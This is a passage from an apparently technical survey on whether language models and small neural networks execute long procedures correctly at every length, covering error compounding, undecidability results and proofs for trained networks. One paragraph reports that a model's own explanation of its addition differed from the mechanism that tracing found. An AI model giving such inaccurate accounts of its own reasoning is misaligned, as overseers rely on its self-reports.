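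A tidier account comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who studied three mid-sized models on numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that the models store a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, which counting goes around once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 units. On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/T, so adding two numbers means adding their angles:

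> cos(2π(a + b)/T) = cos(2πa/T)·cos(2πb/T) − sin(2πa/T)·sin(2πb/T)

The circle with period 10 gives the last digit. All four periods divide 100, so the circles cannot distinguish 95 from 195, and the model must use the stored size to tell them apart. The two accounts may well be compatible, since a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 is both a heuristic and a periodic function.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit is 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method is correct, but the tracing found a different one. A model's own explanation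 is therefore poor evidence for step correspondence.

The three studies don't provide direct evidence about long numbers. There are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and a million pairs from 0 to 999, few enough to check them all. A longer number takes up several tokens, so the model must line up the two operands' tokens and pass carries between tokens. The studies don't cover these operations, where Bie and colleagues found most of the errors.

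### Puzzles and long procedures

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested language models on multiplication and dynamic programming. According to Raju and Netrapalli's *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026), it suggested that the models lack the expressive power to compute functions composed of many steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where transferring a stack of D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

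*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the test confused limits on output with limits on reasoning. Output limits do matter, because the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves and GPT-5 Pro can handle only 400,000 tokens at a time.

They can't be the whole explanation, however. Raju and Netrapalli kept the tower at ten disks, stated a rule that determines every move, and asked only for the first c moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning, still became less accurate as c grew. The puzzle was solvable and the models had been given the method, so they failed at executing it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same general pattern for nine kinds of puzzle and six models, including GPT-5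 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Success dropped sharply, often by more than half, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle.

Several groups have since measured execution separately from planning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) spelled out a chain of arithmetic operations for 15 open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

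The other two tests in the table below involve tools. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses puzzles in which the model must reach a target order by swapping neighbouring items, with or without access to an exact solver. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests whether the open model gpt-oss-120b can compute MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code. Exact tools do the arithmetic, but the model must call them in the right order and copy four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next.

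| Study | Task and model | Help allowed | Length | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Running sum, GPT-5 | written reasoning | 2,176 steps | about 80% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Running sum, Claude 4 Sonnet | written reasoning | 432 steps | about 80% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Running sum, Gemini 2.5 Pro | written reasoning | 120 steps | about 80% |
| Panda and colleagues | Arithmetic chain, mean of 15 models | written steps | 5 steps | 63% |
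| Panda and colleagues | Arithmetic chain, mean of 15 models | written steps | 95 steps | 20% |
| Guo and colleagues | Swapping puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 | written reasoning | over 20 swaps | 35% |
| Guo and colleagues | Swapping puzzle, Claude Opus 4.5 | exact solver | over 20 swaps | 94% |
| Pai and Xian | MD5, gpt-oss-120b | written reasoning, exact tools | 196 calls | 21 of 105 runs |

Pai and Xian describe success on a majority of completed runs (21 of 34), but the other 71 runs with that provider never produced a code. Some of those were development runs that the researchers had stopped. In the swapping puzzles, the solver finds the whole solution, so the comparison measures more than bookkeeping. Very large numbers explain only part of the decline in Panda and colleagues' test, since accuracy still fell from about 60% to 34% when every value stayed below 100.

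Models perform much better when they write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test.

More recent models also do worse on longer tasks, though the evidence comes from a less strictly defined task. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. When run in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped much less in Codex CLI, so the software around a model also affects how well it handles long chains.

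### What 99.99% per step amounts to

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and the model never repairs one. Then all t steps are right with probability p^t. For p = 0.9999 and t = 10,000,

> 0.9999^10,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 0.37

If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, a model that averages one error in 10,000 steps completes a run of that length without error only 37% of the time. The chance drops below 90% after about 1,050 steps. To reach 99% over 10,000 steps, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. For any per-step accuracy p below 1, the chance of completing t steps without error, p^t, goes to zero as t grows. Under these assumptions, the model is therefore correct at every length only if its error rate is exactly zero.

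Long runs without an error are still possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports one on a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves. A system with 99.99% accuracy per move would have a chance below 10^(−45) of finishing without an error, so this system's effective error rate must have been far lower than 0.01%.

The independence assumption can fail in several ways, but it is roughly right in some cases. Bie and colleagues found that several models' carry errors in long sums look like independent coin flips, with somewhat fewer errors at the last such carry.

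A model's error rate may rise during a run. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and found that its accuracy at the 100th turn fell as the share of wrong answers grew. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models with written reasoning did not. Guo and colleagues fitted GPT-4o's error rate at step d of their puzzles as 0.02 + 0.001·d. At this rising rate, the chance of a perfect run would fall to one half after about 22 steps, compared with about 35 at a constant 2%.

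Errors may also cluster. In seven of Pai and Xian's long runs, the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of MD5's 64 rounds, and none of those runs succeeded. This fault lies in the procedure the model follows, and an average per-step error rate hides it. Raju and Netrapalli found that the formula p^t fits their data poorly. In their own formula, which allows for correlated errors, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls as a power of the length. This formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did fit when the prompt imposed one digit-by-digit method. They suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods at different lengths. If so, tests on short sums may not test the algorithm the model uses on long ones.

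Finally, two errors can cancel. A model that tracks parity and flips its answer by mistake with probability ε at each step is right at the end whenever it has made an even number of mistakes. This has probability

> (1 + (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2

which is about 57% for ε = 0.0001 and t = 10,000, although only 37% of runs are free of errors. Something similar happens in practice. For seven of the models in Panda and colleagues' study, 12–20% of examples had a correct final answer despite a wrong intermediate value.

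### What written steps and tools leave to prove

A model that writes out its steps runs the same network again and again, and each pass reads the text so far. The text serves as the running state that a transformer otherwise lacks. If s_t is the correct state after t steps, the claim to prove is:

> whenever the text correctly records s_0, …, s_t, the model next writes s_(t+1)

If the model also starts and stops correctly, induction proves it correct for any number of steps. The invariant is that everything written so far is correct.

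A single step is usually much simpler than the whole task, but the text grows with every step, so a claim about one step must still hold for inputs of many lengths, and thinning attention can still break it. The step also includes finding the right instruction. In *Debugging code world models* (2026), a model trained to simulate running programs tracked the order of five items with 90% accuracy over 128 steps when given the correct commands. When it had to write the commands itself, accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it wrote the wrong commands.

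An ordinary program can remove this problem by giving the network a fresh prompt for every step. In long addition, each step needs only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible prompts. If the network answers all 200 correctly, and always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the combined system adds numbers of any length that fits in memory. This would be a proof from a finite check, but the program carries out much of the algorithm, including lining up the digits and storing the result. *LEAD* (2026) argues from experiments that a long task must be broken into parts to be executed reliably.

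The condition about identical answers matters in practice. Pai and Xian point out that the hosted models they used can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. M(x) is then not a function of x, and a correct answer on one run doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a later run. It is also impossible to check every input to a step of MD5, because the step combines several 32-bit numbers.

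Pai and Xian had a second copy of the model do this arithmetic three times and took the majority answer. If each attempt were wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority would still be wrong about 0.03% of the time. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that all three attempts share.

If the model writes a program and runs it, most of the proof is about the program, which standard methods can verify. We must also show that the network calls the tool when it should, passes it the right program and inputs, and reports the result correctly. Bie and colleagues saw errors even when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, because it sometimes did not use the tool and sometimes miscopied the tool's answer. In Guo and colleagues' study, the models still failed on 6–24% of puzzles when given the exact solver, because of mistakes in formatting, parsing and copying.

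Python reliably adds two 100-digit numbers, but the network still has to copy 200 digits into the program and up to 101 digits from its output into the answer. Copying arbitrary strings is one of the tasks that Huang and colleagues proved are outside the class covered by their length-generalization theorem.

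## Theorems on what a finite check can establish

Checking 200 prompts can prove a digit-by-digit adder correct because the surrounding program never sends the network any other prompt. A network that reads whole strings has infinitely many possible inputs, so tests on short strings prove something about long ones only if no network of that kind can match the specification on every short string but violate it on a long one.

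### When someone can compute the test length

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, showed when this kind of argument is available. They consider any class of programs that always halt, with a measure of size such that only finitely many programs have size c or less. The length complexity N(c) is the smallest length such that any two programs of size c or less that compute different functions disagree on some input no longer than that. N(c) is always finite, because there are finitely many such pairs and each pair disagrees on some string.

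N(c) is also the shortest training length that guarantees success for an ideal learner, which is given the right answer for every string up to that length and returns the smallest program that fits. Data up to that length rule out every wrong function of size c or less, as in Huang and colleagues' proof.

To use this, a learner or tester must compute N(c) or an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that an algorithm can do so exactly when the equivalence problem is decidable, meaning that a single algorithm can decide, for any two programs in the class, whether they compute the same function.

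If an algorithm computes an upper bound B(c) on N(c), we can decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to length B(c), where c is the size of the larger program. They are equivalent if they never disagree on these strings. Conversely, if an algorithm decides equivalence, we can compute N(c) by listing all programs up to size c and using the algorithm to set aside the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, we try strings in order of length until the two programs disagree. Every search ends because the two programs are known to differ, and the longest string found has length N(c).

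For finite automata with at most n states, Chen and colleagues give a bound of 2n − 2 on the length of the strings to test. The automaton for PARITY has two states, so the bound is 2, and there are seven strings of up to two letters: the empty string, a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. If a machine is known to be an automaton with at most two states, testing it on these seven strings can therefore prove that it computes PARITY. The proof needs the cap on the number of states, because without one no finite set of tests is enough.

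A cap on the number of states is sometimes known for a neural network. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a recurrent network whose state is D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. A network with two four-bit numbers has 256 states, which gives a test length of 510. There are about 2^511 strings of up to 510 letters over a two-letter alphabet, far too many to test.

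Yet someone who has the weights can easily compare this network with the PARITY automaton by running the two machines side by side. There are only 256 × 2 = 512 pairs of states, and a computer can quickly check whether the machines give different answers in any pair they can reach. When the required test length is long, checking outputs alone takes a lot of computation, but a proof that uses the network's internals may still take little.

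### Letter counts that encode an equation

Some classes have no computable bound. Chen and colleagues give context-free grammars as an example. These grammars describe nested structures such as programming-language syntax, and their equivalence problem was already known to be undecidable. Chen and colleagues left the question open for general C-RASP programs, the counting programs that match transformers. Yang and colleagues then proved that C-RASP has no computable bound either, even for programs of depth two, where one count may depend on another.

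The emptiness problem asks whether a program accepts no string. For C-RASP, emptiness and equivalence reduce to each other. Given programs P and P′, one can write a program that accepts a string when exactly one of them does, and this program accepts nothing exactly when P and P′ are equivalent. Conversely, a program accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to one that always rejects.

The proof relies on Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Diophantine equation has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn any Diophantine equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm for emptiness could therefore be used to decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution, so no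 such algorithm exists.

Any Diophantine equation can be broken into steps of three kinds: x = c for a constant c, x + y = z, and x·y = z. Each unknown gets its own letter, which occurs as many times as the unknown's value. For example, the string "xxxyyzzzzz" encodes 3 + 2 = 5. To check it, the program compares the total number of x's and y's with the number of z's.

Multiplication takes more ingenuity, because C-RASP can add and compare counts but not multiply them. The solution is to write z's in blocks, one block for each y, and force every block to contain as many z's as there are x's. Two extra letters, written here as Y and Z, help with the bookkeeping. The string for 2 · 3 = 6, with spaces added for readability, is

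```
xx  zzyZZY  zzyZZY  zzyZZY
```

It has two x's, three y's and six z's. The program enforces the pattern with these rules:

- every x comes before all the other letters;
- y and Y alternate, starting with y and ending with Y;
- a z occurs only while y and Y have equal counts, and a Z only while y is one ahead;
- at every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's so far equals the number of x's;
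- at every Y, and at the end of the string, z and Z have equal counts.

The last two rules make the blocks equal, as the counts show:

| Position | z's so far | Z's so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| first y | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| first Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| second y | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| second Y | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| third y | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| third Y | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The Z's bring the difference back to zero after each block, so one fixed test works for any number of blocks. If the second block had three z's, the difference at the second y would be 3 and the program would reject the string.

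A rule holds at every position if the number of positions that break it is zero, so checking the rule requires a count. Because counts also determine whether a position breaks the rule, the program has depth two.

To encode a whole equation, the string has one segment for each step, with a separator between segments. The program finds a letter's segment by counting the separators before it. It also checks that a letter used in two segments occurs equally often in both, so that each unknown has the same value throughout. Every accepted string then encodes a solution, and every solution gives an accepted string.

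For example, the smallest solution of the classical equation x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The segment that computes x² contains x² z's and equally many Z's, so the shortest string that the corresponding program accepts has more than six quintillion letters. On every shorter string, this fairly short program gives the same answer as one that always rejects, so testing those strings cannot distinguish the two. Other equations give programs whose first disagreement occurs at an even greater length, and no computable function of program size gives an upper bound on all of these lengths.

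The theorem also holds for transformers with two or more layers whose precision inside attention grows with the logarithm of the input length, since those recognize exactly the C-RASP languages. Yang and colleagues point out that it covers Limit Transformers too. So no general formula can compute, from the size of a task's program, the threshold N₀ that Huang and colleagues' theorem does not specify.

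Yang and colleagues recount earlier results for larger classes. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proved emptiness undecidable for transformer encoders with average-hard attention and logarithmic precision, and *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2026) did the same for transformers that spread their attention uniformly. C-RASP is more restricted than either class, so its undecidability is the stronger result, because an algorithm for a larger class would also have to handle every C-RASP program in it.

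### Restrictions that make the length computable

All the positive results take something away from C-RASP or from the transformer. Chen and colleagues' one-layer programs read a string of n bits and accept it when

> a·(number of ones) − b·n − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. MAJORITY has this form, with a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0. For this class, strings up to a length of order T² are enough. The reason is easiest to see when d = 0, because the program then tests whether the share of ones exceeds the fraction b/a. Two different fractions with denominators up to T are at least 1/T² apart, and a string slightly longer than T² can have a share of ones that falls between them.

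The first layer of their two-layer programs applies K tests of this kind at every position, each checking whether the share of ones so far exceeds a fixed fraction. The second layer takes a weighted count of the positions that pass and compares it with a fixed multiple of the length. The bound is T^O(K), which is polynomial in the constants but exponential in K.

This does not contradict the undecidability theorem, because these two-layer programs have no additive constants. They cannot express the condition that the count of y's is one more than the count of Y's, which the multiplication encoding needs. Yang and colleagues prove that these programs also cannot recognize balanced brackets nested at most four deep, which ordinary C-RASP can do with a six-line program.

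Izzo and colleagues bound the length for transformers themselves, but they guarantee only approximate agreement. For one-layer Limit Transformers with fixed precision, the required length N is of order

> max( 2^(p/γ), L²·Δ⁷·s⁶·τ² / ε² )

The first term is the length at which rounding to p binary places turns softmax into average-hard attention, where γ is the smallest score gap. In the second term, s is the size of the alphabet. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period after which position vectors repeat, and τ is the greatest distance at which relative position affects attention. If two such transformers differ by at most ε on every string up to length N, they differ by at most a constant multiple of ε on every string.

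The proof replaces a long string x with a short string z in which, for both networks, the letters receiving attention occur in nearly the same proportions as in x. Each network then gives nearly the same output on z as on x. Since the two networks nearly agree on z, they also nearly agree on x.

With 16 binary places and a gap of one half, the term 2^(p/γ) is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion letters. Izzo and colleagues note that the switch may happen at much shorter lengths. In their experiments, the error on longer strings levelled off, and it did so at a lower value when the training strings were longer, in line with the theory. For a yes-or-no task, approximate agreement is enough only if the specification's output always differs from the decision threshold by more than the permitted error.

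Izzo and colleagues also bound the length for two-layer transformers with exact arithmetic, and this bound can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights. Yang and colleagues think this is compatible with their own theorem because Izzo and colleagues assume a limit on how fast the feed-forward layers' outputs can change, whereas every known translation of C-RASP into a transformer uses a function whose output can jump, apparently to test whether two counts are exactly equal.

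### Fixed precision and exponential lengths

If a transformer rounds everything to a fixed precision, including its attention weights, there is a computable bound on the input length that needs checking, whatever the number of layers. Such transformers correspond to C-RASP₊, which cannot subtract counts and so can in effect count only up to a threshold. Yang and colleagues prove that if two C-RASP₊ programs differ, they differ on some string whose length is at most exponential in the programs' size.

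The proof rewrites each program as a formula using only the operation "at some earlier position". For example, "there are at least three a's" becomes "there is an a, with another a somewhere before it, and another before that". The formula can be much longer than the program, because a count of one million takes seven digits to write in the program but a million nested steps to express in the formula. An older theorem by Etessami, Vardi and Wilke guarantees that if a formula using only this operation accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is polynomial in the formula's size.

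In the worst case, a finite check must include inputs whose length is exponential in the size of the program. For example, a very short program can accept only the string of exactly one million a's, so it agrees with the always-reject program on every string of up to 999,999 letters. For transformers, this worst-case length is exponential in a polynomial of the precision, width and number of layers.

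The type of attention matters even at fixed precision. Bergsträßer and colleagues study unique-hard attention, in which each head picks the leftmost or rightmost position with the best score. These heads can look up the most recent position of a certain kind, which lets them check the order of letters in detail. For this model, the emptiness and equivalence problems are EXPSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve them with memory exponential in the size of the network, and they are as hard as any problem that this much memory can solve.

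The hardness proof uses strings that contain their own numbering. With four bits, such a string has the form

> 0000a₁#0001a₂#0010a₃# … #1111a₁₆#

where each aᵢ is the content of one memory cell. A small transformer can check that every number is one more than the number before it. With N bits it can check 2^N cells, and so it can verify a written record of a computer with that much memory. Such a computer may run for a number of steps that is doubly exponential in N before it halts. The shortest string that the transformer accepts can therefore have a length that grows roughly like 2^(2^N), and for N = 10 that is a number with 309 digits.

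### Transformers as automata that never go back

Henry and colleagues show that if two softmax transformers have the same outputs on every string up to an explicit length C, they have the same outputs on every string. The result applies to transformers with fixed precision throughout, no position vectors and no normalization layers. The proof depends on what information these networks can retain.

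In their arithmetic, a sum overflows once it contains some fixed number r of equal positive terms, and an attention head whose sum overflows returns zero. A head's output therefore depends only on how many earlier positions of each kind there are, with all counts of r or more treated alike. The network's information about earlier positions consists of facts such as "there have been at least three positions of this kind", which can become true as the string continues but can never become false again.

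An automaton with this memory can stay in its current state or move to a new one, but can never return to a state it has left. The PARITY automaton returns to "even so far" after every second a, so no transformer of this kind computes PARITY at every length. We therefore know, without testing, that any network of this kind trained on PARITY fails on some input. A large enough transformer of this kind can compute PARITY_50, which needs only thresholds.

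Two transformers can be compared by running them side by side as one machine, with an added final state that the machine enters at the first disagreement and never leaves. Like each transformer, the combined machine cannot return to a state it has left. In a shortest string that leads to disagreement, every letter must move the machine to a new state, because deleting a letter that left the state unchanged would give a shorter string that also leads to disagreement. The string is therefore no longer than the longest possible chain of such moves. If C is an upper bound on the length of that chain, two transformers that agree on all strings up to length C agree on all strings.

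Henry and colleagues bound the chain in two ways, and C is the smaller result. One way is to count the switches. Let F be the set of numbers available, and let the first network have L layers, width D, and d numbers in each head's key. In each layer there are |F|^d possible keys, |F| possible numbers in each of the D value coordinates, and r thresholds for every combination. Adding the same count for the second network, whose sizes have a prime, and one step for the disagreement gives

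> C₀ = r·( L·D·|F|^(d+1) + L′·D′·|F|^(d′+1) ) + 1

The other way ignores the width and considers how deeply facts about the past can be nested, as in "an a that had a b before it, which had an a before it". Each layer adds at most r levels of nesting. For an alphabet of s letters, with L now the number of layers in the deeper network, this gives the binomial coefficient

> C₁ = (r·L + s choose s)

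For realistic sizes, C₀ is enormous. With 8-bit numbers, F has 256 members, and with 64 numbers per key, the factor |F|^(d+1) is 256^65 = 2^520, or about 3 × 10^156.

C₁ can be much smaller. For a two-letter alphabet it equals (rL + 2)(rL + 1)/2, which is only 231 if rL is 20. But there are about 2^232 strings of up to 231 letters, or 7 × 10^69, which is too many to test. An 8-bit network would also have a larger r. With 256 evenly spaced values, r is about 128, and two layers give a C₁ of about 33,000. A large alphabet increases C₁ even more. With rL = 20 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the length C₁ itself is about 4 × 10^75.

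Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not yet give realistic numbers for actual models. They also prove that any bound of this kind must grow at least linearly with the number of layers and with the size of F. The lemma also applies only if the specification is a transformer of the same kind, which excludes MAJORITY as well as PARITY. "The same outputs" means identical output vectors at every position.

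The argument does yield something practical for average accuracy. In a random string, each letter has a chance of at least 1/s of moving the combined machine forward, until it reaches a state that it can never leave. After enough letters it has almost certainly reached such a state, and further letters then change nothing. Henry and colleagues prove that if two transformers disagree on at most a fraction ε of all strings up to length K, they disagree on less than 3ε of all strings up to any greater length, provided that

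> K ≥ s·( C + ln(1/ε) + √( ln²(1/ε) + 2C·ln(1/ε) ) )

For C = 231, two letters and ε = 0.01, K is 564. Suppose a tester draws 459 strings at random from all strings of up to 564 letters. If the true rate of disagreement were 1% or more, the tester would have less than a 1% chance of seeing no disagreement. A few hundred tests can therefore support a claim about average accuracy at every length, while under the same theory it would take 10^69 tests to establish exact equality. But the average is over uniformly random strings, and such a sample will almost never include a string like 300 a's in a row.

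### Undecidable does not mean unprovable

Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every C-RASP program. It leaves open whether someone can prove a particular program or transformer correct at every length.

For example, the equation x² = 2y², with y at least 1, has no solution, because 2 divides x² an even number of times and 2y² an odd number of times. The C-RASP program that encodes it therefore accepts no string of any length. This two-line proof covers every string, whereas a tester who tried strings one after another would never finish.

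The theorem implies that every reliable proof system lacks a proof of equivalence for some equivalent pairs of C-RASP programs. If a reliable system had a proof for every equivalent pair, an algorithm could take any pair and alternate between listing proofs and trying strings until it found either a proof that the programs are equivalent or a string on which they differ. It would then decide the equivalence problem, which no algorithm can do. Fixing the specification in advance does not remove this limit, because testing emptiness already means comparing every program with the same one, which rejects every string.

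So nobody can guarantee in advance that a proof will exist for whatever network training produces. Yang and colleagues' proof doesn't show how often this matters in practice. Its hard cases are networks that encode equations, and it gives no evidence about whether ordinary training would produce them. Verification tools that can stop and report no answer also often succeed on problems that are undecidable in general.

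A decidable problem may still be impossible to solve in practice. The problem is decidable for every device with fixed precision, but the best explicit bound for a small transformer requires more tests than anyone could run. Bergsträßer and colleagues' result is more discouraging than a long test length, because it applies to every algorithm, including those that read the weights. But it too concerns the worst case. For a particular network, the work a proof takes depends on how many different internal states the network can reach, and for the small recurrent network compared with PARITY there were at most 512 pairs of states to check.

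## Trained networks proved correct at every length

Researchers have proved a few trained networks correct on inputs of every length. Most of these proofs resemble the check of 200 prompts for long addition, because ordinary code stores the data, the network makes one small decision at a time, and only finitely many decisions can come up.

*Sketchpad* (2026), which concerns arithmetic with a small vision-language model, states the principle as a theorem. At every step the network receives a view v of a workspace, and its answer f(v) determines what the surrounding code writes there. Let T(v) be the correct answer. The network's run then matches the correct run at every length if and only if

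> f(v) = T(v) for every view v that occurs in some correct run

One direction follows by induction, since the two runs start with the same workspace and each correct answer keeps their workspaces the same. For the other direction, if different answers always change the workspace differently, a wrong answer to a view from a correct run makes the network's run diverge from the correct one. Views that could come up only after a mistake don't matter, because a network that passes the check never makes a first mistake.

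If only finitely many views can occur, a computer can check them all. The hard parts are training a network to have this form and proving that the list of views is complete.

### Recursive programs

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, gave what they believed to be the first such proof for a neural program. They used an existing design, the neural programmer-interpreter, in which an LSTM directs a computation on a scratch pad. At each step the LSTM receives the symbols under a few pointers and the name of the running program. It outputs the next subprogram to call, or a signal to return. Ordinary code carries out the most basic subprograms, such as writing a digit or moving a pointer. Every call starts with the LSTM's hidden state at zero, and a stack keeps the caller's hidden state until the call returns.

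The training data are traces, which list every call in a correct run. In the original trace for addition, the program ADD calls ADD1, which adds one column of digits, and then LSHIFT, which moves the pointers one column to the left. It repeats the pair until the columns run out. Cai and colleagues changed the trace so that ADD calls itself after the first column:

```
Original             Recursive
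ADD                  ADD
  ADD1                 ADD1
  LSHIFT               LSHIFT
  ADD1                 ADD
  LSHIFT                 ADD1
  ...                    LSHIFT
                         ADD
                           ...
```

In the original version, a single run of ADD makes 10,000 calls to add two 5,000-digit numbers. The hidden state carries over between calls, so its value at the last column may depend on every earlier column, and a longer sum may produce a hidden state that no test has covered. In the recursive version, each run of ADD handles one column and then starts a new run with the hidden state reset to zero, so the new run doesn't depend on how many columns came before. Each run has the same small number of steps, and each step takes a few symbols as input, so a run can receive only finitely many input sequences.

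To list these sequences, the researchers start with every combination of symbols that the pointers can show when the main program begins. They follow the correct program from there. After each basic operation they work out what the pointers may show next, and for each subprogram they work out what it can leave behind. They repeat this until nothing new appears. Then they choose ordinary problems whose correct runs contain every sequence on the list, run the trained network on them, and compare its trace with the correct one. The networks for all four tasks passed:

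| Task | Training traces | Problems that cover every case |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort | 3, arrays of 6 or 7 | one array of 10 |
| Topological sort (ordering a graph so that every edge points forward) | 6, graphs of 5 or 7 vertices | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4, arrays of 5 | one array of 10 |

A single array can be enough because the quicksort network's only inputs from the scratch pad are the answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the current number is at most the pivot. The network never receives the numbers themselves, and an array of ten numbers produces every sequence of answers that matters.

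Recursion helped most on bubble sort. Cai and colleagues first trained networks on 100 traces of sorting two-number arrays, then tested them on 30 random arrays of each length. The non-recursive network sorted 6.7% of arrays of length 3 and none of length 8. The recursive network sorted every test array at every length tested, up to 90. A network in which only the outermost program called itself also sorted none of length 8, because the loops inside each pass still got longer with the array.

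The proof, however, is for a second bubble-sort network. The first received the digits in the array, which made the list of cases much longer and harder to derive, so the researchers replaced the digits with the result of comparing them and trained again on the three traces in the table. For addition, the recursive and original versions were both right at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits, after training on all 200 traces, but only the recursive version has a proof. When the researchers trained on just five one-digit sums, the recursive version still added long numbers whose columns all came from those five sums, while the original version failed.

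The proof relies on the scratch pad, the pointers and the stack working correctly. For bubble sort, it also relies on a counter outside the network that signals when there have been enough passes. The researchers derived the list of cases by hand, and the proof depends on that list too. Their list for addition assumes that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros, though they say it is easy to extend. The check runs the trained network itself, so it accounts for rounding as long as the copy in use computes in the same way.

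### Networks small enough to read

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, did without both traces and external memory. They looked for recurrent networks so small that a person can follow the arithmetic. For a network G and training data D, they minimized

> |G| + |D:G|

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the network's units, connections and weights. The weights are fractions, and 2/5 takes fewer bits than 399/1000. The second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the network's predictions, and it shrinks as the predictions improve. A network that memorizes accidental patterns in the data takes more bits to write down, which increases the first term.

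Gradient descent cannot minimize this score, because the length of a fraction jumps as the fraction changes, so Lan and colleagues used an evolutionary search. The search kept 125,000 networks and, over 25,000 generations, copied the better ones with random changes to their units, connections and weights.

One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, with # marking both ends. Given 500 strings with n at most 22, the search found a network with one hidden unit, a counter that goes up by 1 at every a and down by 1 at every b. Each of the three output units holds the number for one possible next symbol. Negative numbers count as zero, and dividing the others by their sum gives probabilities.

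| Symbol just read | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for # | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| # at the start | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| k-th b, k < n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| n-th b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | # |

The table's four rows prove the theorem for every n. Induction on the number of symbols gives the counter column, and the outputs depend only on the last symbol and whether the counter is above zero. In the last row, the output for # is tiny, but it is the only positive one, so dividing by the sum of the outputs makes it 1. The 70% and 30% are the true frequencies in the training data, and every predicted probability is correct to within about 0.0000003. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 no longer changes the counter once it reaches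 16,777,216.

### The binary adder, line by line

The same search found a network that adds binary numbers of any length, from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. At step i the network receives one digit of each number, x_i and y_i, starting from the lowest. Its three units compute

> s_i = x_i + y_i + c_(i−1)
>
> c_i = s_i / 2, rounded down
>
> z_i = s_i − 2·c_i

where c_0 = 0 and z_i is the output. Lan and colleagues show by induction that c_i is always the carry. To write this out in full, let X_k, Y_k and Z_k be the numbers formed by the first k digits of x, y and z. The inductive invariant is

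> X_k + Y_k = Z_k + 2^k·c_k, and c_k is 0 or 1

1. Before the first step, all four quantities are zero, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds after k steps. The next sum s_(k+1) adds two digits and a carry, each of them 0 or 1, so it is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Half of that, rounded down, is 0 or 1, so c_(k+1) is again 0 or 1. What remains, z_(k+1), is also 0 or 1 and therefore a proper binary digit.
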